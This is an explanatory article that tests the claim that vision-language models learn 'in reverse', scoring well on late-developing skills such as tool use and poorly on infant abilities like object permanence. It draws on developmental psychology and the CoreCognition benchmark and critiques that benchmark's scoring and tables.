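# Do Vision-Language Models Learn in Reverse? Advanced Skills and Missing Physical Intuitions

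## What is the claimed reversal, and in what order do children learn these things?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video frames as input, so a user can ask it about a photograph of a pulley or a clip of someone pouring water from one glass into another. Several research groups have given VLMs tasks modelled on those that psychologists use with children. They report an apparent reversal of the developmental order, in which the models do well on abilities that children acquire late and badly on abilities that children acquire as infants or in their first years at school.

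*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this pattern from its benchmark, CoreCognition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, got 98 percent of questions about using objects as tools right, while people got 92 percent. On questions about object permanence, the understanding that an object continues to exist when it can no longer be perceived, the model got 32 percent and people got 88. In a typical question, a ball goes under one of several cups, the cups change places, and the model must say where the ball is. Questions in the benchmark have two to four options, so guessing would give between 25 and 50 percent. Other models did better on permanence (OpenAI's o1 got 57 percent), but none of the leading ones came near the human score.

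Those models are now old. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for much newer ones on a game with three cups, where guessing gives 33 percent. Claude Opus 5, made to answer at once, scored 32 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, allowed to write out its reasoning first, scored 96 percent on games with five swaps and 34 percent on games with sixteen. The weakness remains, but its severity depends on how long the game is and whether the model may reason before it answers.

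### How a vision-language model works

Most VLMs consist of a language model with a visual front end. This front end, an image encoder network, cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that captures what the patch contains. A second, usually much smaller component, the projection, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, a step Li and colleagues describe as aligning visual features with the language model's embedding space. The language model then processes the patches much as it processes the words of the question and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

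Developers usually start with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text and an encoder trained on captioned pictures. They train the two together on more captioned images, then on questions and answers about images. LLaVA, an influential early model, learned to converse from ChatGPT's output, and this method became common. In the usual training process, the model never picks up an object, drops it or looks behind it.

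Frame sampling complicates any video test of hidden objects. A VLM receives a clip as a series of sampled frames, sometimes only one per second. Qwen3.5, the open model that Ye and colleagues built on, took in their cup videos at eight frames per second and merged each pair of neighbouring frames into one unit covering a quarter of a second. If the frames are too far apart, two identical cups can swap places between them without any visible sign. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, state the requirement as 2d < Δ, where d is the furthest any object moves from one frame to the next and Δ is the smallest distance between two objects. When this holds, each cup is closer to its own previous position than to any other cup's, so the frames contain enough information to tell the cups apart. Liu and Lee made every swap last two seconds so that even one frame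 per second would be enough. On a video without that precaution, a low score may reflect the sampling rather than a failure to grasp object permanence.

### Piaget's stages and the hidden toy

The usual standard for "early" and "late" is the four stages of cognitive development described by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980). In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants learn through their senses and movements. In the preoperational stage, from two to seven, children develop language and pretend play, but they cannot yet transform information in their minds and reverse the transformation. They learn to do this with concrete things in the concrete operational stage, from about seven to eleven, and with abstract and hypothetical matters in the formal operational stage, which begins at eleven or twelve. Li and colleagues sorted their twelve abilities by these stages,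 with permanence in the first and tool use in the last, a placement that is open to argument.

Piaget's evidence on object permanence came from watching infants search for hidden objects. When someone covers an attractive toy with a cloth, a six-month-old does not try to lift the cloth, despite being able to lift cloths and grasp toys. At about nine months, the infant does lift it. Piaget concluded that for the younger infant, the toy has ceased to exist.

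Even then, infants' grasp of permanence looked fragile to him. When a nine-month-old has found a toy several times at place A and then watches the experimenter hide it at place B, the infant often still searches at A. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error.

Search is a flawed measure because an infant might understand that the toy is still there but not know how to get it. The infant must move the cloth in order to take the toy, and Piaget himself observed that infants begin such two-step actions at about nine months as well. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they show on a particular test. The same distinction applies whenever a model fails a task.

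### The drawbridge experiment

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that needed no reaching. Twenty-one infants, on average five months and twelve days old, watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their interest wore off. The experimenters then placed a yellow box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event the screen stopped when it met the box, at 120 degrees, and came back. In the impossible event it carried on through the full half-circle, through the very space where the box stood, and on its return revealed the box intact. (A one-way mirror and a second, identical screen did the trick.)

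The design is clever because it separates surprise from novelty. The infants had seen the full swing many times, so the shorter swing was the new movement. An infant for whom the hidden box no longer existed should therefore have looked longer at the shorter, possible swing, but the infants looked longer at the impossible full swing. A control experiment tested whether they merely liked big movements. The box stood off to one side, where a full swing would break no physical law, and the results supported the original interpretation.

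This method, which psychologists call violation of expectation, compares responses to possible and impossible events. In infants, the response measured is looking time. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used the drawbridge test with even younger infants, and most writers have since quoted three and a half months as the age for object permanence. The gap between looking and reaching also appears when there are two hiding places. According to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, eight-month-olds look longer when a hand retrieves a toy from the wrong place, though many infants of that age would still search in the wrong place themselves.

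### Core knowledge and the dispute over looking times

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, one of the drawbridge experimenters, did the most to develop the theory of core knowledge, which grew out of results like these. According to this theory, humans start life with a small set of systems for objects, space, number and agents, and build later learning on them. The object system includes a few principles: solid things do not pass through each other (solidity), things move along connected paths (continuity), and they do not affect each other at a distance (contact).

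Not every physical intuition belongs on that list. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found that infants of six and ten months expected a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path. They found no sign that infants of four and six months expected the path to be smooth, as inertia requires. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* reports that adults and children of four to six can set the principles aside after seeing a little contrary evidence on a screen.

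How well supported these findings are depends on what it means when infants look longer at an event. Paulus (2022) argues that the violation-of-expectation method relies on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychology should abandon it. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as a valid tool backed by thousands of studies. Sceptics mainly propose that infants are responding to something visual, such as a new shape, path or brightness, rather than to the event's impossibility.

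The best evidence on that point is a meta-analysis by Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, which pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a small standardised difference of 0.29. They also looked longer at events that were only visually new, with a standardised difference of 0.24. If infants looked longer at unexpected events only because those events were visually new, the same factors should have predicted both effects, and they did not. Showing infants something repeatedly until they lost interest was associated with a larger response to visual novelty but made no difference to the response to unexpected events. Age mattered only for unexpected events, with older infants showing a smaller effect.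 One test for publication bias suggested that weak results were missing from the literature on unexpected events, but another found no sign of it.

Measurements of infants' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, are less encouraging. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* found the effect only in the older group. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (Michel, Langeloh and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 infants aged nine to ten months on four kinds of violation, including solidity, and found no clear general effect. However, a study of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the looking data.

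The looking effect seems to be real but small, and not just a preference for new sights. It doesn't prove that a five-month-old understands object permanence as a five-year-old does. The pooled studies tested expectations about people's actions as well as about objects, so the average effect doesn't measure object permanence alone.

### Conservation comes later than infancy

The reversal claim also relies on a second group of tasks, conservation tasks, which children learn to pass at a different age. Conservation is the understanding that an amount stays the same when only its shape or arrangement changes. In the number task, a child sees two rows of tokens, equal in number and length, and agrees that they have the same number. The experimenter then spreads one row out and asks again. According to *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain*, children below six or seven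 tend to answer that the longer row has more.

In the other versions, too, the child agrees that two things are equal, sees one of them change, and then judges whether they are still equal. In *Embodied Action Improves Cognition in Children*, children poured equal amounts of liquid into two identical containers, emptied one into a narrower container, and then said whether the amounts were the same or different, and why. The plasticine version starts with two equal balls, one of which then changes shape. For length, the experimenter typically moves one of two equal sticks so that the ends no longer line up.

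Children master different conservation tasks at different ages, usually between about six and eight. Piaget used the term horizontal décalage for the way a child can apply a principle to one material and still fail with another. He took success on these tasks as the mark of concrete operations. On another account, younger children fail because they struggle to hold back a rule of thumb that usually works, such as "longer means more". On either account, conservation is early only in comparison with formal reasoning, and a model that fails a conservation task has not failed at something babies can do.

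| What the child does | Approximate age |
|---|---|
| Looks longer when a screen seems to pass through a hidden box | 3½ to 5 months |
| Lifts a cloth to get the toy underneath | 8 to 10 months |
| Searches in the right place after seeing a toy go to a second hiding place | 12 to 18 months |
| Finds a toy that changed place while out of sight | 18 to 24 months |
| Judges that a spread-out row still has as many tokens | 6 to 7 years |
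| Judges that liquid or clay keeps its amount in a new shape | 6 to 8 years |
| Reasons systematically about abstract and hypothetical cases | from 11 or 12 years |

The first four rows all concern hidden objects, and their ages span more than a year and a half. A cup game with swaps is much more like the fourth row than the first, because the ball moves while hidden. Liu and Lee found that most of the models they tested were close to perfect on clips where the cups never moved, but their scores fell steeply after a single swap. A poor score on shuffled cups is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability a three-and-a-half-month-old infant has.

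### Moravec's paradox

Long before VLMs, researchers suspected that tasks easy for people are hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was very hard, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the same decade. The common explanation is that evolution had many millions of years to make seeing and moving efficient and effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent.

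Li and colleagues present their results as a possible explanation of Moravec's paradox, but the claim of a reversed order is narrower and needs more evidence. Moravec contrasted what adults find effortless with what they find hard. Showing a developmental reversal requires knowing the age at which children acquire each ability and finding that models score higher on abilities acquired later. A model's poor performance at something any adult does without thinking fits Moravec's observation, but doesn't by itself establish a developmental reversal.

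### Three claims under one name

Writers on the subject often slide between three different statements:

- (a) Models score lower on early abilities than on late ones.
- (b) In models, late abilities do not depend on early ones, as they are supposed to in children.
- (c) Early abilities improve less than late ones as models grow.

Claim (a) is about the pattern of one model's results, which Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) call an "inverted profile of competence" in *Baby Vision*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Its preview version scored 49.7 percent on *Baby Vision*'s basic visual tasks, while adults scored 94.1 percent. The two tests have no common scale of difficulty, so the comparison depends mostly on the adult score.

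A single model's profile cannot test (b), so Li and colleagues checked whether models that scored higher on one ability also scored higher on another. Permanence correlated only weakly with most of the late abilities, which they interpreted as a missing foundation. This inference is less secure than the one for (a). If nearly all models score close to chance on permanence, the differences between their scores are mostly random, and the correlation will be weak whether or not the late abilities depend on permanence. A strong correlation would not establish dependence either, because better models may be better at everything.

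Claim (c) concerns how steeply accuracy rises with model size. Li and colleagues fitted a line for each ability and compared the slopes. Either (a) or (c) can be true without the other. A model family might start very low on permanence but improve quickly with size, so that (a) holds for now and (c) is false. Or the smallest models might already score near 100 percent on an early ability, so that its line is flat because there is no room to improve, not because the models have a deficit.

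None of the three is about the order in which any model learned anything. Scores from a finished model describe its abilities at one moment, so they don't show a sequence like a child's development. Comparing small models with large ones doesn't show one either, because each of them is also a finished model. Finding the order of learning requires testing the same model repeatedly while it trains.

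Ye and colleagues did this for one ability. They modified Qwen3.5 so that it could carry information forward from frame to frame, then trained it on cup and card games. On the shell games, its training error stayed flat for about 1,200 steps, then fell almost to zero within the next 300. On games of fifty swaps, longer than any in training, its accuracy was 35 percent after 1,000 steps, which is close to guessing. It rose to 86 percent after 1,500 steps and 99 percent by the end of training at 2,500. Testing whether development is reversed would require curves like these for permanence, conservation and mechanical reasoning, all from the same training run.

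## What did the largest test of the reversal find?

The largest test of the reversal is CoreCognition, the benchmark behind the scores given earlier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Li and colleagues wrote 1,503 questions on twelve abilities and tested 230 VLMs on them, 25 proprietary and 205 open. The open models had between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team ran the test with eleven different prompts and collected more than 3.8 million judgments in all. They presented the work in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, so the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

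### Twelve abilities in three stages

Five of the abilities belong to Piaget's sensorimotor stage. Besides object permanence, they are boundary (seeing where one object ends and the next begins), continuity, spatiality and perceptual constancy. Continuity is the expectation that an object holds together across space and time, so if the front of a train sticks out of one end of a tunnel and the rear sticks out of the other, they belong to the same train. Spatiality concerns where things are relative to each other. Perceptual constancy means knowing that a thing keeps its size, shape and colour when the distance or the light changes. For example, a bridge running out to sea only seems to get narrower.

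The four abilities in the concrete operational stage are conservation, intuitive physics, perspective-taking and hierarchical relation. Perspective-taking means working out what someone sees from another position, which Piaget tested with a model of three mountains. Hierarchical relation covers classes within classes (all roses are flowers, but not all flowers are roses) and chains of comparison, such as inferring that stick A is longer than stick C because A is longer than B and B is longer than C.

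The remaining three, in the formal operational stage, are mechanical reasoning, tool use and intentionality understanding (inferring people's goals from their actions). The benchmark has no questions for the preoperational stage, because Li and colleagues regard it mainly as a transition to the next stage.

### From a psychology experiment to a test question

Twelve annotators with college-level training in cognitive science, computer science or statistics wrote the questions. For each ability, they first drew up five to ten prototypes, general scenarios that can generate many questions. The permanence prototype, the ball under shuffled cups, came from classic infant experiments. Annotators turned it into several videos, for instance with a yellow ball, and added a question, a list of options and the correct answer. Across the benchmark, they took pictures and clips from the internet, public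 datasets, image generators and simulators, and filmed some themselves.

Each question had to be one that a model without the tested ability would get wrong, that depended as little as possible on anything else (such as recognising unusual objects), and that could not be answered from the text alone. Annotators from other groups checked every question twice and threw out those that failed. Twenty paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk then answered the questions, and the team rechecked the ones that people consistently got wrong. This probably raised the human scores a little, because the team did not recheck questions that only models got wrong.

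Li and colleagues deliberately made the questions harder than the laboratory tasks they come from. They argue that models built on language models with the knowledge of educated adults need a demanding test. As a result, CoreCognition tests permanence with questions meant for adults, and the human scores come from adults.

### How the scoring works

Some models tend to pick the first or last option, whatever the question. To cancel this out, the team asked each question as many times as it had options, moving the options round one place each time, and took the share of correct answers. A stricter rule would give credit only when the model is right every time. Under that rule, a model guessing at random among four options would get credit for one question in 256, instead of one in four under averaging, and scores on questions with different numbers of options would be very hard to compare.

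Many models answer in sentences, so the team also had to work out which option each answer meant. They first compared the answer with fixed templates. If that failed, four language models read it, and the team accepted a reading when at least three agreed. About 6.5 percent of answers still matched no option and counted as wrong. The team dropped twelve models for which at least a fifth of answers failed to match. (The paper's main text gives the number of models as 230, while its appendix counts 231 tested and 219 kept.)

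To compare abilities, Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the chance level for that ability. The raw accuracies also rise from early to late abilities, though the choice of scale affects how steep the rise looks.

### The scores

In October 2025, Cai, Wang and colleagues reran the benchmark on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and calculated the score expected from random guessing on each ability (*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*). The table combines their figures for guessing and GPT-5 with Li and colleagues' figures for people and two earlier OpenAI models. All numbers are percentages.

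| Ability | Stage | Guessing | People | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensorimotor | 38.9 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Continuity | Sensorimotor | 26.4 | 78.9 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 69.4 |
| Permanence | Sensorimotor | 40.0 | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 70.0 |
| Spatiality | Sensorimotor | 29.4 | 75.6 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 69.9 |
| Perceptual constancy | Sensorimotor | 49.7 | 90.7 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 92.7 |
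| Intuitive physics | Concrete | 48.3 | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 | 75.8 |
| Perspective-taking | Concrete | 40.1 | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 | 80.0 |
| Conservation | Concrete | 48.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 96.3 |
| Hierarchical relation | Concrete | 30.3 | 71.9 | 57.5 | 75.5 | 83.8 |
| Intentionality | Formal | 26.7 | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 85.2 |
| Mechanical reasoning | Formal | 36.5 | 87.7 | 77.5 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
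| Tool use | Formal | 22.4 | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 99.6 |
| All questions | | 37.7 | 87.0 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 84.4 |

GPT-4o, released in 2024, partly fits the claim because it was strong on an advanced skill and weak on earlier ones. It beat people by five points at tool use but trailed them by 35 on permanence, 33 on intuitive physics and 49 on perspective-taking, where it scored barely above chance. Two other results don't fit the claim. It did slightly better than people on boundary, an ability of early infancy, and ten points worse on mechanical reasoning.

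GPT-4o scored below people by an average of about 13 points on the sensorimotor abilities, 29 on the concrete operational ones and less than one on the formal ones. Its largest deficit was therefore on what children learn at school age. The reversal in its scores consists of a much smaller deficit at the last stage than at the earlier ones, but the deficit does not grow steadily towards infancy.

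Li and colleagues tested that contrast across models with paired t-tests. Such a test takes the difference between two scores in each pair (here, presumably, one model's scores on two stages), averages the differences, and divides the average by its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the mean difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of pairs. Formal against concrete operational gave t = 22.68, and formal against sensorimotor gave t = 28.15. Both p-values are far below one in a billion. The team reported no test of the concrete operational stage against the sensorimotor one.

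With so many models, even a modest difference gives a very large t, and many of the models come from the same family, so they are not independent. The p-values therefore overstate the certainty, though the direction of the result is hardly in doubt. The tests also don't rule out that the late questions were simply easier. However, people averaged between 84 and 87 percent on all three stages, so the late questions were not much easier for adults.

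The pattern was much the same across companies. It also held when the team ran separate analyses for models that accept single images, several images or video, for different types of prompt, and for only the 25 best models. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 68.3 percent overall, a point behind GPT-4o. The best model, o1, scored 12 points below people according to the published scores, but almost 16 points below according to the paper's text.

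Several leading models scored below the guessing rate on perspective-taking: 31 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Answers that match no option count as wrong, which can lower a score somewhat, but a gap of ten points suggests a systematic error. For example, a model that always describes the scene from the camera's position would regularly choose the option that describes the wrong person's view.

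### Which abilities go together

Li and colleagues used Pearson correlations to check whether late abilities depend on early ones. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Many of the correlations were below 0.4. The high ones, above 0.65, were mostly between late abilities, though hierarchical relation, which belongs to an earlier stage, also correlated strongly with them.

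Permanence, spatiality and continuity correlated weakly with most later abilities. Perspective-taking, conservation and intuitive physics also correlated weakly with abilities outside their own stage.

Besides the problem of scores near chance, the choice of models affects the correlations. They were somewhat higher when the team included all 120 models that could take several images, and lower among the best models. Li and colleagues attribute the higher values to weak models failing at everything. That may be right, but a group of only strong models also has a narrower range of scores, which lowers correlations even between related abilities.

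Another of their results points the other way. They compared the CoreCognition scores with the same models' results on 26 public benchmarks and nine higher-level abilities from SEED-Bench, a broad test of image understanding. Scores on ten of the twelve CoreCognition abilities, all except perspective-taking and intuitive physics, strongly predicted nearly all of these results. The exception among the benchmarks was ChartQA, a chart-reading test, and the team suspects this is because it depends mostly on understanding text.

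They take this as evidence that core knowledge is essential for higher-level abilities. But the correlations inside CoreCognition are weak. Permanence has little to do with the advanced skills in the same benchmark, which would be surprising if it were a foundation for advanced skills in general. More likely, most of the twelve scores partly reflect how good a model is in general.

### Do larger models do better?

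Li and colleagues fitted lines to accuracy against model size and found that seven of the nine sensorimotor and concrete operational abilities improved significantly less with size than the formal ones. The exceptions were hierarchical relation and perceptual constancy. Perspective-taking got worse as models grew, which the team attributes to an egocentric bias that strengthens with size. They concluded that scaling alone will not give models core knowledge.

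A line through hundreds of models mixes size with everything else that differs between them, such as age, training data and design. Models from one family make a cleaner comparison, and the rerun by Cai and colleagues includes three such families. Their scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Permanence | Perspective-taking | Conservation | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 52.5 | 31.5 | 69.1 | 90.4 |
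| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 52.5 | 28.6 | 89.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 52.5 | 28.4 | 91.7 | 88.3 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 40.0 | 23.0 | 76.0 | 82.3 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion | 45.0 | 31.9 | 85.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 42.5 | 47.3 | 72.8 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.5 | 61.2 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 96.3 | 99.6 |

The Qwen results match the scaling claim on permanence and perspective-taking. A model 24 times as large did no better on the first and slightly worse on the second. In the same family, however, conservation rose by more than 20 points, and tool use, which started at 90 percent, did not rise at all. In the GPT-5 family, every score improved from the smallest version to the largest, and perspective-taking improved most. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, and their training may also differ, so the results don't prove that size caused the improvement,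 but they do show that perspective-taking need not stall or decline as a family of models gets stronger.

### Reasoning models

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might help with questions where the first impression is misleading, like the narrowing bridge. Li and colleagues compared these reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same or closely related models, including Kimi-VL, the InternVL3 series and several built on Qwen. They found no significant difference on ten of the twelve abilities. Reasoning models were worse at perspective-taking (p = 0.0037) and better at perceptual constancy, though the second difference (p = 0.0669) misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The reasoning models' overall average was slightly, but not significantly, higher.

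The team's explanation differs by ability. Tool use and intentionality left little room to improve. Mechanical reasoning did leave room, but the team suggests that it needs an internal model of the machine, which written reasoning cannot replace.

These were all open models from late 2024 and early 2025, when the method was new. The proprietary o1 beat GPT-4o by 17 points on intuitive physics, 12 on perspective-taking and 18 on hierarchical relation, but lost to it by 8 on boundary and 7 on spatiality. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that it's too early to conclude that reasoning doesn't help in general.

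### Telling the model what the question is about

One of the eleven prompts was empty. Others asked the models to think step by step, take a deep breath, explain the answer as if to an eleven-year-old, or avoid stereotypes, and some promised a 200-dollar tip or threatened a penalty. Most of the prompts did not improve accuracy. The best prompt, by a clear margin, gave a short description of the concept behind the question and raised accuracy by over 6 percent.

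Li and colleagues suggest that the description works as a retrieval cue. They think knowledge about objects appears in so many contexts in the training data that it ends up spread thinly across the network, which makes it hard for a model to find without a hint. If so, part of the deficit is in performance, because the model has some of the competence but fails to use it.

The hint may instead have given the models the answer. The definition of conservation, for instance, also answers most conservation questions, so a prompt that included it would raise scores even in a model with no knowledge of conservation to retrieve. The team does not regard the hint as a lasting solution anyway, because people who use these models will rarely supply one.

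### The authors' conclusion and its limits

Li and colleagues summarize their message for a general audience by saying AI "still lacks basic common-sense understanding" that people acquire effortlessly as young children. They also ran a smaller paired experiment, Concept Hacking, to check whether correct answers came from understanding the concept or from a shortcut, and the results made them more pessimistic. They propose teaching models core knowledge first and only then training them on data at large scale.

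They consider the objection that an artificial intelligence might become general without ever needing human-like core knowledge. They reply that other animals have some of this knowledge too, so it may reflect principles that any intelligent agent has to learn. If so, these abilities should eventually appear in models however developers build them, and the benchmark could be used to watch for them.

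The researchers admit that written questions about pictures also test language, counting and object recognition, and that careful selection could not remove these demands entirely. A model can fail a question about object permanence because it mixed up the cups. The format also excludes purely visual models, which cannot read questions. Some of the scores may be too high because models still find shortcuts in the questions.

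### GPT-5 and the models since

In the rerun, GPT-5 scored 84.4 percent, less than three points below humans. It beat people on conservation, hierarchical relation, perceptual constancy, intentionality and tool use. Its perspective-taking score was almost twice GPT-4o's. It still trailed people most clearly on permanence (by 18 points), intuitive physics (16) and perspective-taking (12). Other leading models of 2025 were further behind, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 57 percent on perspective-taking and xAI's Grok 4 scoring 67.

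By late 2025, the weakness had shrunk from most of the early abilities to a few. The remaining differences still leaned in the predicted direction. GPT-5 trailed people by an average of about 6.5 points on the sensorimotor abilities and 2 on the concrete operational ones, and led by 2 on the formal ones. It is easy to read too much into gaps this small, and Cai and colleagues point out that the human scores come from a single order of the answer options, while the model scores are averaged over all the rotations.

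The permanence result also seems to rest on very few questions. Nearly all the permanence scores in the rerun are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests forty scored answers. Each question yields one scored answer per option, and a guesser gets one of them right on average, so a guessing rate of 40 percent would mean about sixteen questions. Li and colleagues report more than 95 questions for every ability. If this estimate is right, four more or fewer correct answers would move GPT-5's score by ten points.

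The choice of prompt can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Cai and colleagues reran the questions with a uniform prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and rescaled the results with the formula (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100. GPT-5 nearly matched people overall (78.5 to 79.1) but scored far lower on permanence (37.5 to 80.2). Gemini 2.5 Pro's tool-use score rose from 79 percent correct with the benchmark's own prompt to nearly 100 with the uniform one. That 20-point change on the same questions is larger than most of the gaps between GPT-5 and people.

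Li and colleagues released the CoreCognition questions in July 2025. Two widely used testing toolkits, lmms-eval and VLMEvalKit, added the benchmark in February 2026, which makes it easy to run on any new model. But no scores were found for models released in 2026, and the newest found are GPT-5's.

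## How much of the reversal depends on how abilities were ordered and scored?

To derive a reversed developmental order from raw scores, Li and colleagues had to assign each ability to a stage, choose how to compare questions with different numbers of options, and decide how hard the questions should be. They published the accuracy of thirty models on all twelve abilities, so anyone can redo the calculation with different choices.

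### The shape of the pattern

If the reversal held across all stages, scores would rise from the sensorimotor stage to the concrete operational stage and again to the formal operational stage. The table below shows the average published accuracy for each stage, as a percentage, weighting every ability equally.

| | Sensorimotor | Concrete operational | Formal operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.8 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
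| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 57.3 | 86.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.7 | 50.9 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.1 | 59.5 | 88.0 |
| o1 | 69.8 | 71.1 | 90.3 |
| Average of 23 models | 61.8 | 51.5 | 76.5 |

Of the 23 models in the last row, 22 did worst on the middle stage. The exception was o1, which did about equally badly on the first two stages. The typical 2024 model therefore scored lowest on school-age abilities and highest on those of the final stage. If missing foundations were the main problem, the lowest scores should be on the abilities of infancy.

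Much of the dip in the middle stage comes from perspective-taking, on which the 23 models averaged 33 percent and people averaged 92 percent. Without it, the models' middle-stage average rises to about 58 percent, only four points below their sensorimotor average.

In the rerun by Cai and colleagues, GPT-5's average score rises steadily, from 77 percent in the first stage to 84 in the middle stage and 89 in the last. The middle-stage dip is gone because scores improved most there. This pattern fits the claim of a reversal better than GPT-4o's does, but human scores also rise slightly across the stages.

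### Seven rows that look wrong

The average above leaves out seven of the thirty published rows. Two are for InternVL3-78B, which appears once as an ordinary model and once as a reasoning model. The other five are for QVQ-72B-Preview, VLAA-Thinker, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, Llama-3.2V-11B-cot and R1-Onevision. Perspective-taking scores range from 55 to 83 percent in these seven rows and are at most 55 percent in the other 23. Intentionality scores range from 24 to 35 percent in the seven rows and are at least 51 percent in the other 23.

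As printed, the seven rows contradict the paper's main finding, because all seven models score highest on the sensorimotor stage. Some columns were probably mixed up. The paper's text describes the reasoning models as close to the ceiling on intentionality, but their printed scores for it are around 30 percent. Cai and colleagues also measured InternVL3-78B's perspective-taking at 32 percent, which is close to the 34 percent printed under intentionality for the ordinary version and far from the 71 percent under perspective-taking.

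With those two columns swapped, the seven rows average about 68, 50 and 70 percent across the three stages, which is the familiar dip. Other columns may have moved too, since mechanical reasoning is also oddly low in most of these rows, but the table alone doesn't show which.

The paper's figures for the human average are also inconsistent. According to the text, o1, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B trail people by 15.91, 21.57 and 22.53 points. All three gaps imply a human average of 90.82 percent, but the table lists 86.98. The text may still use older data. An earlier table, on the poster that Li and colleagues showed at ICML, has human scores that average 89.7.

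People's scores on some abilities changed a lot between the two tables, falling from 90 to 72 percent on hierarchical relation and from 95 to 79 percent on continuity. The benchmark had also shrunk from 2,519 questions to 1,503, so the two tables don't score people on the same set of questions. o1 and GPT-5 beat people on hierarchical relation only because the newer human score is so low.

### Dividing by the chance level

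The main chart in the paper shows normalised accuracy, which is accuracy divided by the chance level. Some correction is needed, because 50 percent accuracy is chance level on true/false questions but twice the chance level on four-option questions. However, dividing by chance makes the maximum score 2 on true/false questions and 4 on four-option questions. A model with 70 percent accuracy on true/false questions scores 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4, while a model with 50 percent accuracy on four-option questions scores 0.50 / 0.25 = 2.0.

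Cai and colleagues used the more common correction in their rerun, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which makes a perfect score equal 1 in every format. On this scale the same two models score 0.40 and 0.33, and their order reverses.

This matters for the stages because their question formats differ. According to the guessing rates that Cai and colleagues calculated, a guesser gets 22 percent on tool use and 27 percent on intentionality, but close to 50 percent on conservation, intuitive physics and perceptual constancy. Combining those rates with the published accuracies gives these stage averages:

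| | Sensorimotor | Concrete operational | Formal operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy divided by chance** | | | |
| Perfect score | 2.85 | 2.48 | 3.65 |
| People | 2.36 | 2.10 | 3.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1.98 | 1.41 | 3.21 |
| GPT-5 | 2.16 | 2.08 | 3.31 |
| **Corrected accuracy** | | | |
| Perfect score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

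On the paper's scale, a model that answered every question correctly would still seem much better at formal abilities than at early ones, as human adults do. The high bars for the formal stage in the main chart therefore partly result from the question formats.

The significance tests may share this problem. The poster by Li and colleagues shows its t-values on the chart of normalised accuracy, which suggests that the tests used this scale. If they did, some of the difference they detected came from the scale itself and not from the models' answers.

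Li and colleagues reply that raw and normalised accuracy show a similar upward trend. This is true when the first stage is compared with the last. With the usual correction for guessing, GPT-4o still scores 0.80 on the formal abilities and 0.54 on the sensorimotor ones, a much wider gap than people show. Dividing by chance exaggerates the late advantage but doesn't create it. The correction also deepens the dip, because GPT-4o's 43 percent on perspective-taking falls to almost zero once guessing is removed.

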